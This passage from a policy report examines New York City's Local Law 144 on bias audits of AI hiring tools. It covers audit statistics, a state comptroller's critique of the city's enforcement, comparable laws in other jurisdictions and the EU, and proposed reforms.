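Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger collection of audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell sample, 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8. Much of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios, because a full audit can report more than 20 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, 38% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one that did. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women alone.

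Missing data makes both sets of results uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being measured and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. The first assumption is very unlikely, as the researchers acknowledge, but the results are still quite uncertain under the second.

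### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

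Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. The review therefore found problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and did not cover those that had published no audit.

The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence because most test complaints were misrouted and applicants often can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool. The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. It would not commit to studying why so few people complain, looking for violations without waiting for complaints,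 or fully investigating the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

Both accounts predict stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so both stand to gain if employers take that prediction seriously. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still said only that enforcement could tighten if the city carried out the recommendations.

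### What other governments require

Few other governments have copied the requirement to publish a ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers there must also give notice that they use AI, but in June the state postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. An Illinois employer could therefore be liable for a disparity that Local Law 144 would only require a New York employer to publish.

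Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to disclose a tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The law doesn't require audits, but a court can consider an employer's bias testing when someone sues. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, treat testing similarly and require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Colorado's 2024 law, as originally passed, would have required employers to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year, but legislators delayed it before it took effect.

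The EU's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on vendors. New York City didn't try to regulate them, because most are based elsewhere. Under the Act, vendors of hiring systems will have to check their training data for bias, document how their systems work and declare how accurate they are. These duties now start on 2 December 2027. A vendor can generally assess its own hiring system without an outside auditor, and doesn't have to publish impact ratios.

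New York's Local Law 144 relied partly on the threat that a bad ratio would attract federal attention. That threat is much weaker now that the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, including through Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. Employers therefore have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio and less pressure to fix the tool. Private lawsuits remain possible, and a lawyer may still advise against publishing.

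### The case for and against

The 16 auditors and other experts interviewed for *Auditing Work* mostly supported the law's aims but agreed that it worked poorly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves the ones that follow. The law's supporters can point to practical benefits that don't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. Some clients at first denied the disparities an auditor found, then accepted them and provided fuller data. Audits also gave staff a document they could use to question how their company used AI.

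Besides paying the auditor, employers often have to persuade a vendor to release data, and confidentiality agreements can make this harder. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed its applicants were half men and half women, although the city bars made-up or inferred demographic data. Another auditor said it would be easy to select records that gave "stellar results". Audits done in these ways give employers little useful information about their tools.

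The law may also discourage employers from investigating more than they have to. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege and fix any gaps before they become liabilities. This would keep the findings confidential, like Workday's bias tests. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the ratios they publish would encourage disclosure, but it could prevent rejected applicants from using the best evidence of discrimination.

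Other changes would be easier to defend. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, results at the cutoffs employers use, and ranges that show the effect of missing data. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. They would also make employers report results for the selection process offered as an alternative to the tool. An applicant who finds a ratio of 0.85 and asks for a human reviewer instead currently cannot tell whether that reviewer's ratio is 0.95 or 0.60.
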